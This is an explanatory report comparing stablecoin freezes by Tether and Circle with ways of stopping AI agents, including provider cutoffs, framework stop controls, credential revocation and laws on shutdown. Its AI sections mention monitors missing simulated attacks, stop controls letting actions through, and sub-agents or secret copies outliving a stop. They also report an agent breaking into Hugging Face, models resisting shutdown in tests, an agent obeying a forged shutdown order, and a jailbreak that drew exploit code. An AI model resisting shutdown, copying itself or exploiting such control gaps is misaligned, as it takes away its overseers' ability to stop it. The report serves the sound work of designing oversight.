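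Freezes that serve foreign policy can also affect people whom no government has accused of anything. In March 2025 Tether froze $27 million at Garantex, a Russian exchange under US sanctions. CryptoSlate reports that the freeze forced Garantex to halt its services, which cut off its ordinary customers along with any criminals.

CryptoSlate is more worried about gradual mission creep than about dramatic abuse. The law might stay narrow while issuers screen more wallets, hold money more often and leave users to sort out mistakes later. This could happen without any corrupt motive. It would become capture if officials used the wider powers against critics or rivals, a risk that also arises when governments pressure AI providers.

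### Tornado Cash

An issuer that freezes funds only when legally required can still carry out an unlawful government decision. On August 8, 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer that North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen crypto. Circle blacklisted the sanctioned addresses, which held about 75,000 USDC. Tether did not blacklist them and said that no US authority had asked it to.

A Tornado Cash user deposits tokens in a pool held by a smart contract, receives a secret code and later uses it to withdraw the same amount to a different address. Circle's freeze stopped the contracts from paying out USDC, whether the person with the code was a thief or someone who wanted privacy. Nobody could refund the honest users from the pools, because no operator could change the contracts.

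In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC had exceeded its authority. The law let OFAC block property in which foreigners have an interest. The court held that these Tornado Cash contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them, change them or stop others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, 31 months after adding it.

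It is unclear whether Circle then released the USDC. The ruling was against the Treasury and didn't order Circle to do anything. Circle can't burn tokens in someone else's contract, so if the USDC is still frozen, it is still in the pools. If Circle has lifted the freeze, users who kept their codes can withdraw.

The case is good evidence that a government can direct an unlawful freeze, but it does little to show that someone can turn the power to their own ends. OFAC was trying to stop money laundering, one of the power's stated purposes, and misjudged how far the law let it go. Circle could hardly have refused, since violating US sanctions carries heavy penalties. Its policy of freezing funds only when legally compelled therefore gave the honest users no protection.

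### World Liberty Financial and Justin Sun

The most direct accusation of self-interest concerns World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that Donald Trump founded with his sons and partners. In September 2025 the company blacklisted an address belonging to Justin Sun, the founder of Tron and one of World Liberty's largest investors. The address held tokens worth about $107 million that Sun was otherwise free to sell.

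These were WLFI tokens, which are not a stablecoin. They give holders a vote on some company matters and have no fixed price. A large sale could push the price down and hurt the company and its insiders, which gives them a reason to stop it. Tether has no similar reason to stop someone from selling USDT, which is supposed to stay at one dollar.

Sun sued World Liberty in a California federal court on April 21, 2026. According to CBS News' *Crypto billionaire Justin Sun sues Trump family's World Liberty Financial, alleging fraud*, Sun claims the company pressed him to put hundreds of millions of dollars into its stablecoin, USD1, and froze his tokens after he refused to invest more. He also alleges it secretly gave itself the power to blacklist holders, without a proposal or a vote. In the suit, he values the tokens at up to $1 billion, which probably covers his whole holding at a higher price.

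World Liberty had given a different explanation soon after the freeze. It said it had blacklisted 272 addresses to protect users, most because of phishing and one because it suspected the owner of misappropriating other holders' funds. It didn't name that owner, but many observers assumed it meant Sun. He replied that he had made only small test deposits at exchanges and hadn't sold anything.

If Sun's account is true, this is a clear case of capture, because the company used a security power to punish an investor. If World Liberty's account is true, it acted against suspected theft, but it was still judging a dispute in which it had a financial stake. No court has decided which account is true. The Crypto Times' *Justin Sun Scores Legal Victory Over Trump-Backed World Liberty Financial* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, which makes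 the evidence more likely to become public.

The president's family profits from World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, while his administration regulates USD1's competitors and asks them for freezes. USD1 was worth about $4.6 billion when CryptoSlate examined its terms. BitGo, the custody company that officially issues USD1, can freeze it temporarily or permanently if BitGo believes an address is tied to illegal activity or a breach of the terms. BitGo is separate from World Liberty, and there is no public evidence that anyone has frozen USD1 for political reasons or used a freeze request to hurt a rival.

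### Stolen USDC that victims can't get back

Circle is accused of almost the opposite, profiting by refusing to act. The best-documented dispute comes from Walworth County, Wisconsin, where the sheriff's office investigated two frauds. The Whitewater Banner's *Walworth County Sheriff’s Office Attempting to Recover Massive Fraudulent Losses* gives the sheriff's account. One resident lost $770,000 in retirement savings to a fake investment firm. Another lost $460,000, including his late wife's life insurance, to a romance scammer.

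Investigators traced the stolen money to two wallets. The first held 460,311 USDC, including about 25,000 from a victim in Georgia. The second held 381,235 USDC that had arrived in a single transfer, which made its origin clearer. Prosecutors chose that wallet for their criminal complaint.

Circle froze the second wallet in August 2025 but said it couldn't obey the December warrant to replace the tokens. Unchained's *Circle fights to dismiss Wisconsin contempt case over frozen USDC* reports that the warrant also allowed Circle to hand over the same value in cash. Circle did neither, and in April 2026 prosecutors charged it with one misdemeanour count of contempt.

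On June 30 Circle asked the court to dismiss the case. It repeated that it couldn't replace the tokens, and argued that the charge didn't describe a crime and that the court lacked jurisdiction because the company and the tokens were both in Boston. The court had not ruled when Unchained reported on the motion in July.

Circle's technical defence matches its published code, but it doesn't explain why Circle couldn't pay cash. Circle might have worried about paying twice. If it gave the sheriff $381,235 and another court later released the frozen tokens, whoever held them could ask Circle for the same amount again. According to the sheriff, Circle had earlier cited the lack of legal precedent for reversing USDC transactions, which is also a legal concern rather than a technical one.

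A permanent freeze would remove the risk of paying twice. In a footnote to its Wisconsin filing, Circle said it had reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors on a way to compensate victims. ICIJ explains that Circle would permanently freeze the stolen tokens and then apparently issue the same amount of new ones. Circle wouldn't say whether it could do this for the Wisconsin victim.

Five months later, in the Binance case, Circle similarly agreed to issue replacement tokens to the US government if a court orders forfeiture. This lets Circle compensate victims without adding a burn function. *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026) describes the federal complaint, which covers USDC at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains.

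The federal government filed that claim 25 days after the theft. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) presents this speed as a sign of the department's commitment to victims. By then, the man in Wisconsin had waited 15 months since Circle froze his stolen tokens.

A federal forfeiture case gives everyone with a claim a chance to come forward, so Circle runs less risk of paying twice. Circle also disputes the Wisconsin court's authority over it, an objection it didn't raise in the Binance case. Binance hasn't received the money yet either. The two cases therefore don't establish that Circle helps big companies and ignores pensioners.

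Even so, Wisconsin's complaint isn't the only one. Scott Simons, a detective who worked on the case, told ICIJ he had seen more than a dozen cases in which Circle declined a police request or a court order came too late. Officials call Circle's policy obstruction, while Circle says it protects users from "arbitrary or politically motivated interference". The policy therefore also makes it harder for officials to use the freeze power for their own ends.

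The GENIUS Act might not help the Wisconsin victim, because its definition of a lawful order appears to exclude state warrants.

### Who earns the interest?

Circle keeps the interest on the reserves behind USDC whether or not the tokens are frozen. A freeze helps Circle only by stopping anyone from redeeming them. If the Walworth County sheriff received new tokens and redeemed them, Circle would have to pay out the dollars and would lose the interest on them. This is why the sheriff and the New York prosecutors accuse Circle of profiting from victims' money.

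The sums are small for Circle. At an assumed interest rate of 4%, the 381,235 USDC in the Wisconsin case earns about $15,000 a year, which is probably less than Circle's lawyers cost. ICIJ reported in July 2026 that at least 119 million USDC was frozen. That amount would earn about $4.8 million a year but was only around 0.15% of the roughly $77 billion in USDC that CryptoSlate counted.

The motive also explains only one of the two complaints. If Circle wanted to collect interest on tokens that nobody could redeem, it would freeze as many as possible, but police complain that it won't freeze tokens without a court order. Legal caution explains both complaints better, because Circle risks a lawsuit if it freezes the wrong tokens and may have to pay twice if it replaces frozen ones.

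Circle has far more to lose with the Binance money, because $1.1 billion earns $44 million a year at the same rate. Yet Circle has agreed to issue replacement tokens that the government could redeem. That weakens the case that interest income drives its decisions, although Circle depends on federal regulators and may not have felt free to refuse. Marquez adds that Circle's reserve reports will deserve scrutiny. The ledger would show both the frozen tokens and their replacements, while Circle should need dollars to back only one set.

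Tether could gain more than interest. When it burns 1,000 USDT, it owes $1,000 less but still holds the reserves that backed the tokens. If it never reissues them, it keeps the $1,000. Tether told ICIJ it had reissued $1.1 billion to the authorities and victims, but it hasn't published a list that matches each burn to a reissue, so outsiders can't check whether it has kept any of the money.

Lawsuits may give issuers a stronger incentive to freeze than interest does. The Drift plaintiffs say Circle "substantially assisted the attackers" by failing to freeze stolen USDC. Blockworks' *Frozone of DeFi* predicts that they will struggle to show that the ability to freeze creates a legal duty to do so. If they succeed, an issuer that hesitates could owe hundreds of millions of dollars. Issuers would then have good reason to protect themselves by freezing first and investigating later, even if that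 harmed innocent holders.

### Forged requests and stolen keys

People outside the issuer and the government could also misuse the freeze power. Private plaintiffs can do so by obtaining a sealed court order on weak evidence. Criminals might impersonate the police. They have already used hacked police email accounts to trick technology companies into handing over users' private data, a practice the FBI warned companies about in 2024.

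A freeze request from a hacked police account would pass Tether's check of the sender's email domain. The risk is greatest in urgent cases, when Tether may act before it receives formal documents. A forger could use a freeze to hurt a competitor or extort the owner of the frozen coins. There is no well-documented case of a forged request causing a stablecoin freeze, and Tether may make further checks that it doesn't disclose.

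A thief with enough of an issuer's keys could freeze honest holders, unfreeze stolen tokens and, in Tether's case, destroy balances, all without having to fool anyone. Multisignature control makes this much harder, though the Drift attackers tricked their way past a similar protection. No thief is publicly known to have taken over Tether's or Circle's freeze keys.

### Which kinds of capture are documented?

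No court has found that Tether or Circle froze someone's stablecoins for a corrupt or self-serving purpose. Sun's case comes closest, but it involves a different kind of token and its central claim is unproven. Governments have used issuers to pursue foreign policy, mostly within the purpose of sanctions law. Issuers also earn money on the reserves behind frozen coins, but the record does not show that this income determines whom they freeze or repay. Someone could also use a forged request or stolen keys to freeze coins.

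The lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that capture is rare. Wu and colleagues studied frozen USDT addresses, and the grounds for freezing most of them aren't public. Those freezes may well be justified, but a freeze made as a favour to an official would look the same on the ledger.

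## How can a running AI agent be stopped, and how does it differ from a frozen token?

Tether can freeze someone's USDT by changing one entry in a table, but an AI agent has no equivalent. Its model may run on one company's servers and its software on another's, and it may act through accounts at dozens more. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt it: the model itself, the agent's connections to tools, the server running its software, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Several companies usually control these. Interrupting the agent at any of them doesn't recall the messages it has already sent or cancel the orders it has already placed.

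Perez also distinguishes the model from the program around it. A model asked to send an email only writes a request to send it. The program holds the login to the email account and sends the email. People can therefore stop an agent by cutting off the model's output, which leaves the program working, or by preventing the program from acting on that output, which leaves the model working.

### The provider's model service

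A provider can stop one deployer by disabling its access key, or all deployers by withdrawing the model. In the earlier example of the manufacturer whose agent bought 500 motors from a new supplier, the agent's software kept running without new replies from the model, and such software can still carry out instructions it has already received. If the manufacturer has set up a second provider's model as a backup, the agent may continue buying almost without interruption.

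The provider can reactivate the key about as easily as Tether can lift a freeze, but the agent won't necessarily resume where it stopped. Prices may have changed in the meantime, and someone has to work out which tasks it finished.

Providers rely on monitoring to know when to step in. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the procedure OpenAI adopted after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. When an AI monitor flags an agent, staff must pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Tether took a similar time, 23 minutes, to freeze the Binance thieves' USDT after a warning. But an agent that places an order every five seconds could place 360 in half an hour. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

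Monitors also miss attacks. In work on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed the same 20 every time.

### The deployer's software

The deployer can usually stop the agent's program directly. Developers tend to build agents with ready-made software called a framework, which includes controls for pausing to get a person's approval, cancelling a run and setting a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six widely used open-source frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. None reliably held back every action its controls appeared to cover.

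The most common fault occurs when the agent takes several actions at the same time. Suppose the manufacturer's agent asks a manager to approve the change of supplier and, in the same step, sends the new order. The framework pauses the request for approval but not the order, so the supplier already has the order by the time the manager says no. Khan found this fault in five of the six frameworks, and the sixth has no approval step before an action.

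When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, the fault let an action through in 215 of 1,200 runs. The fault didn't appear on more realistic tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time. Everyday deployers may therefore not notice it until an agent happens to plan its work differently, or an attacker feeds it text that makes it do so.

Cancelling has a similar weakness, because an action that the framework has handed to a separate worker process can still take effect after the framework reports the run as cancelled. When a paused agent restarts, LangGraph may repeat actions that the agent completed before the pause. If one of them was a payment, the supplier could get paid twice, whereas lifting a stablecoin freeze never repeats an earlier payment.

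Khan's remedy is a separate program outside the framework that must approve every action before it reaches the outside world. It blocked all the faults in the tests and delayed each action by about a millisecond. It works only if every action passes through it, just as Tether's blacklist stops only the kinds of transfer that its code checks.

An agent may also have started other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents interact, warns that sub-agents can keep running unseen after someone terminates the agent that supervised them. It recommends passing the stop signal down to them, which requires the deployer to know they exist.

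### Credentials and tool permissions

An agent needs passwords or digital keys to use other companies' services. The deployer can withdraw these, and so can the service that accepts them. In the manufacturer's case, the bank could cancel the payment card even if the manufacturer and the model's provider did nothing.

Revoking an agent's permissions or credentials is the most selective way to stop it. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks credentials. Axios reports that an operator can use it on a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The model and the program keep running, and the program may try to reach the same goal with another tool. The deployer or the service can undo the stop by restoring the permission or issuing a new credential.

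Cancelling a credential doesn't necessarily stop actions the agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case that fits the manufacturer. Suppose the agent reserves a lorry and puts a message confirming the booking in a freight company's queue. The manufacturer then cancels the task, revokes the agent's login and sees the software shut down. All three stops worked, but the freight company's system can still read the message and turn the reservation into a booking.

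Zhu and Wang want every service that might act on the old authority to put up a barrier against it and account for whatever it accepted earlier. An operator would then learn that the authority has stopped having effects, that it hasn't, or that nobody can tell. If a service offers no way to check, the outcome stays unknown however long the operator waits. In their small set of tests, an action the agent had already scheduled went through in three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew the authority, but was rejected in the two runs that added barriers.

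Even the best of these answers doesn't mean that anyone has reversed what the agent has already done. The manufacturer would know that the agent could make no more bookings, but it would still have to collect 500 motors.

### The cloud, the chips and the power supply

The agent's program runs on a server that belongs to the deployer or a cloud company. Shutting the server down stops the program without relying on the framework's own controls. But anyone with a copy of the program can start it again on another server, and the model stays available to its other users.

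Export controls already restrict who can buy AI chips, but Perez points out that they don't govern what the owners do with them. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a licence that has to be renewed periodically. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist but would need to be made harder to get round. A data centre's chips also serve many customers, so withdrawing a licence to stop one purchasing agent could cut off other customers too.

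Cutting the power is even cruder. It can corrupt the logs that investigators need to find out what the agent did, and it does not affect orders at other companies. Turning the power back on restores the machines, but the deployer may have lost the record of how far the agent had got in its work.

### How one withdrawal can reach every sub-agent

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, which is meant to solve the problem of agents that outlive their supervisor. A deployer would register each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. The agent would get a credential, and any sub-agent it started would get a credential derived from that one, with no wider powers. Software checkpoints would compare each action with the terms of a contract before allowing it.

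Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent has started one sub-agent to compare prices and another to book freight, and the manufacturer wants to stop all three.

1. The manufacturer tells the system to withdraw the purchasing agent's authority. A breach of contract, an expiry date, a binding official decision or unregistered copying could also trigger the withdrawal. If the contract allows time to fix a breach, that period runs first.
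2. The system sends the withdrawal to the purchasing agent's checkpoint, which then refuses any further action covered by AULA.
3. Both sub-agents' credentials become invalid because they derive from the purchasing agent's. Nobody has to find the sub-agents or stop them separately.
4. The network passes the withdrawal to the checkpoints of suppliers and freight companies. If the freight sub-agent tries to book a lorry, the freight company's checkpoint turns it away.
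5. A registry records the new status, and a log shows when the authority ended and when the activity stopped.

The fourth step is weak because it depends on other companies. A freight company may still accept the booking if it doesn't use AULA or hasn't yet received the withdrawal. Someone who takes payment in USDT doesn't have to check anything, because Tether's contract automatically blocks transfers from a frozen address. AULA is like a list of stolen credit cards, which protects only the shops that check it. Credentials that expire quickly would shorten the period after a withdrawal when companies might still accept the agent's bookings, but wouldn't eliminate it.

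The manufacturer can also be legally bound by what the agent does in that gap. Under common law, a business that has presented an agent as acting for it can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard that the agent's authority has ended. The manufacturer might owe money for a lorry booked after the withdrawal. AULA's contracts could treat a recorded withdrawal as notice to the companies that signed them, but it would take legislation to make it count as notice to everyone else.

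If the agent had secretly copied itself, the copy would have no derived credential for the system to void, though companies using AULA would refuse to deal with it because it wouldn't be registered. Blycha and colleagues concede that their design can't prevent someone from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside the system. They haven't yet measured how much harm the design would prevent, but they plan to do so by simulation.

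Withdrawing authority from many agents at once can stop some that should keep running. Suppose the freight sub-agent also works for a second manufacturer. *VERA* (2026), a technical design for revoking permissions across companies, would withdraw one named link in the chain of authority, so that an agent with another valid source of authority stays active. Zhu and Wang add that the sub-agent must formally switch to the second manufacturer's authority and drop the first one's jobs. Otherwise it could keep carrying out the first manufacturer's withdrawn orders under the second one's name. Circle had no similarly selective option when it froze the DFINITY bridge.

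AULA also allows a partial stop. The manufacturer could bar its agent from placing new orders but let it arrange transport for the motors it had already bought, which would avoid much of the disruption in the original example.

### Cutting off an agent's money

Companies can cut off an agent's payments through existing networks. Denton argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that losing access to systems such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe could act as a kill switch in practice. Denton works in payments at the Bank of England and was writing in a personal capacity on its staff blog, Bank Underground.

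The argument starts with money, which an agent can use to hire people, buy advertising or rent computers to run copies of itself. A few large companies handle most payments, and they can already see and block transactions because sanctions and money laundering laws require it. They could use the same tools on agents. If fears about agents turned out to be exaggerated, regulators could relax the rules, so this approach is easier to reverse than a ban on building the models.

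Denton suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping what they can spend, flagging unusual payments and preparing powers to deny service in dangerous situations. A cap seems more useful than a freeze for ordinary mistakes. Denton describes an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking the journalist it was working for. A $20 limit would have prevented the purchase, but a freeze afterwards would not have recovered the money.

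Agents can also pay in stablecoins. *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, by Airre and Lijour, describes a payment system called x402, in which an agent asks a website for a service, the site replies that it requires payment, and the agent pays and asks again. According to x402's own figures, it had handled over 35 million payments by January 2026, worth about $10 million in total, or less than 30 cents each on average.

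If an issuer froze the wallet of an agent that pays this way, the agent could no longer buy services with that token from that address. An agent that rents its own servers and has no other money would be affected most, because it would stop running when its prepaid time ran out. It could keep working until then, possibly for weeks.

In most other cases, an agent could still do a lot after a freeze. It could pay with a company card, another token or a new address, if it had one with money in it. It could also do anything that requires no money, such as deleting its deployer's files or breaking into another company's computers. Denton's claim that agents can't act at a meaningful scale without financial access therefore seems too strong, at least for agents whose deployers pay for the computing.

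Many agents may never have their own wallets to freeze. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls it a mistake to assume that companies' agents will need their own money. If the manufacturer's agent draws on the manufacturer's main USDC address, Circle could stop the agent only by freezing that address, and the company might then miss its payroll. Circle would also struggle to tell which addresses agents use, because nothing on the ledger distinguishes an agent's payment from a person's.

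Companies closer to the agent can be more precise. Airre and Lijour point to the businesses that verify and carry out x402 payments, which can refuse a payment without freezing anyone's balance. They also propose giving an agent a small allowance and requiring a human's key for anything larger. The deployer could then cut off the agent's money by not topping up the allowance. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, has also added controls for customers whose agents trade there.

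A wallet doesn't make an agent independent of its operators either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two fields, notes that whoever runs the agent's model or servers can still shut them down. Denton expects stablecoin issuers and exchanges to remain points of control over agents that use crypto. The thefts from Drift and Binance suggest this control is limited, since an agent could swap its stablecoins for ether as the thieves did.

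### Testing the comparison

First, a token freeze is easier to verify than an agent's shutdown. Anyone can confirm a freeze by checking the blockchain's single authoritative ledger. An agent, however, can run as several copies on different companies' computers, so its deployer may see one copy stop and have no way to tell whether another is still running.

The developer of an open-weight model can stop distributing the files but can't recall copies that people have downloaded. In this respect the model resembles ether, which has no issuer to freeze it, more than USDT. Someone trying to stop an open-weight agent depends on its deployer, its cloud company or the services it tries to use, much as investigators tracing stolen ether depend on exchanges.

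A frozen balance stays intact, but an agent stopped halfway through a task can leave things worse than if it had never started or had been allowed to finish. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover.

Perez compares stopping an agent to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators follow a set sequence because cutting the power suddenly can cause an explosion or a leak. An agent's operators might block new orders first, then deal with messages already in queues, and turn off the model last. An issuer freezing an address has no such sequence to follow.

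Stablecoin issuers have dealt with holders who try to move their tokens before a freeze, but the tokens themselves are passive. An AI agent could itself resist being stopped, and some AI models have acted to prevent their own shutdown in tests. This is a reason to prefer controls the agent can't alter, such as a bank's power to cancel the agent's card.

Agents can also be too willing to stop. Perez describes a stranger who changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent deleted its files, handed over its administrator privileges and shut down. A forged police request to Tether poses a similar risk, though the agent had even less evidence of who was asking than Tether would.

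Stopping an AI agent is most like freezing a token in how it affects bystanders. One model may serve millions of people, much as one contract may hold thousands of people's USDC. A provider that withdraws a model stops all the agents that depend on it, including those doing nothing wrong. Providers can be more selective than issuers, because each customer normally has a separate access key, so a provider can cut off one problem deployer alone. But if the problem is the model, or the provider can't tell which users an order covers, it may have to cut off everyone.

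| Point of comparison | Freezing a stablecoin | Stopping an AI agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control by a private company | The issuer can disable tokens without the holder's consent | A provider can disable a deployer's access without its consent | Yes |
| Harm to bystanders | Freezing a pool blocks all its users | Withdrawing a model stops every agent that relies on it | Yes |
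| Gaps in enforcement | The blacklist blocks only transfers that the code checks | A stop blocks only actions that pass through a control | Yes |
| Who can act | The issuer always can | A provider can if it runs the model, but an open-weight model may have no outside provider | In part |
| Selectivity | The issuer can pick an address but not one person's share of a pool | A provider can often pick one customer, and a deployer one permission | In part |
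| Undoing the stop | The holder can use the same tokens again | The agent can run again, but someone may have to repair or finish its work | In part |
| Cutting off money | The holder can't spend the frozen tokens | The agent loses one way to pay but can still do anything that needs no money | In part |
| Confirming the stop | Anyone can check the ledger | Copies and queued actions may go unnoticed | No |
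| Condition during the stop | The balance stays intact | A half-finished task may cause damage | No |
| Resistance | The token does nothing, though its holder may move it | The agent itself may work against the stop | No |

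## Who may order an AI system stopped today, and how has that power been used?

A company that runs an AI model can cut off a customer under its own terms, without asking a court or a regulator. Few laws let a government official stop a running AI system, and when the US government wanted to restrict one in June 2026, it used export controls.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* gives three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. Banned users can appeal by logging in and filling out a form. The company promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. Users on personal plans who are banned for breaking the usage policy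 can still export their data.

The table sets these bans beside the Tether freezes that BlockSec counted. The figures for late 2025 come from Anthropic's previous report.

| | Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Tether, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans or freezes | 1.45 million accounts | 11.4 million accounts | 4,163 addresses |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 | Not published |
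| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 | 150 |
| Reversals as a share of bans or freezes | 0.12% | 0.37% | 3.6% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% | Unknown |

Tether lifted its freezes at about ten times the rate at which Anthropic reversed its bans in 2026, but their error rates may not differ by as much. A successful appeal is fairly good evidence of a mistake, while a lifted freeze may only mean that a temporary hold ended. Someone who loses a free chatbot account can also quickly switch to a competitor, so they have much less reason to appeal than someone with 100,000 USDT frozen.

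Anthropic's figures are still more informative than Tether's, because they include the number of appeals. At least 42,000 of the bans were probably mistakes. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, since users with a good case are more likely to appeal.

The share of appeals that succeeded tripled between the two periods. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The longer trend is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, but describes only violations of the usage policy. The later reports also mention the terms of service and unsupported regions.

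These figures don't show how many AI agents Anthropic has stopped, since an account may belong to a student with homework questions or to a manufacturer that depends on it for purchasing.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, as it stood in May 2026 for stops of every kind, whether by companies, courts, regulators or the machines themselves. After setting aside 80 incidents to develop the coding rules, Perez had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. The models first assessed whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents. For the remaining 1,213, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether someone could have stopped it. Perez settled disagreements using rules fixed in advance and decided some of the hard cases personally.

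The 972 incidents without a stop (80%) include some in which people responded. A security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop because the harm was already over. This rule is hard to apply consistently. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after a car killed a pedestrian, as a stop, although the case looks similar.

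Companies made 110 of the 241 stops, either by withdrawing their own systems (76) or by cutting off someone else's (34). Government agencies ordered 58 and courts 41. A technical cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, caused the other 32.

Perez also examined why nothing stopped the system in some incidents. In 340, someone could have stopped it but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the legal power or duty to stop the system (506 incidents) or the technology to do so (126).

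That result depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps by definition, and Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. The pattern reverses for agents, where the technology was missing in 30 of the 35 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent. Most of these incidents involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about a purchasing agent.

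Using language models to classify the incidents adds some uncertainty. Claude and Codex agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models agreed, and five needed correcting.

The 80% finding is more reliable than the finding about legal gaps. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% had no stop. But half of the incidents in the database date from 2024 or earlier, and only about a tenth involve systems that act with little supervision, so the finding describes reported harms from AI in general much better than it describes today's agents.

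### What the laws require

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding rules about stopping AI systems in seven. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The others work by suspending a service or withdrawing permission to use it. California's law, for example, requires an AI company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system in a way that leaves it unable to label its output as AI-made.

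The EU AI Act gives private parties the power to stop an AI system. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure, must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use of such a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

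If a water company uses a high-risk AI system to control its pumps, the EU AI Act requires the system's provider to build in a way to stop it. The company's staff can use this control, and the company must suspend the system if it becomes dangerous. Public officials may not use the control. The Act also doesn't define a safe state, which for a water supply might mean that some pumps keep running.

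If an AI system breaks the rules, national authorities can require its operator to fix it, withdraw it from the market or recall it within no more than 15 working days. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use, but this is slower than using a kill switch.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had a similar power over general-purpose models, which most agents run on. Under Article 93(1)(c) it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use this power to take a hosted model away from every deployer in the EU, but the power is poorly suited to stopping one deployer's agent.

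Under Korea's more direct law, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the order must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government with no dedicated body to use it. Vietnam's law divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, companies must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require them to suspend or recall it.

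None of the 40 documents specifies the order in which to shut down an agent's parts. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit the companies to delaying or withholding models, but don't cover stopping a model that is already running.

A government can also stop an AI system by using a general power unrelated to AI, as one did in the largest stop of 2026.

### The June 2026 directive

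On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, the company withdrew both models from everyone.

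The government hasn't published the directive, so most of what is known about its grounds comes from Anthropic, which objected to it. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards.

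Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials had reason to act quickly if they believed that a public model could help people break into computers.

Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Every model it later tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had received only verbal evidence and knew of no harm from the technique. It also argued that no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry.

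Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe AI. It wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The way the dispute ended fits Anthropic's claim that the problem was small, though the company had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government then lifted the controls. One filter would probably not have satisfied officials if they had found a deeper danger in the model. The filter still inconveniences some users because it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

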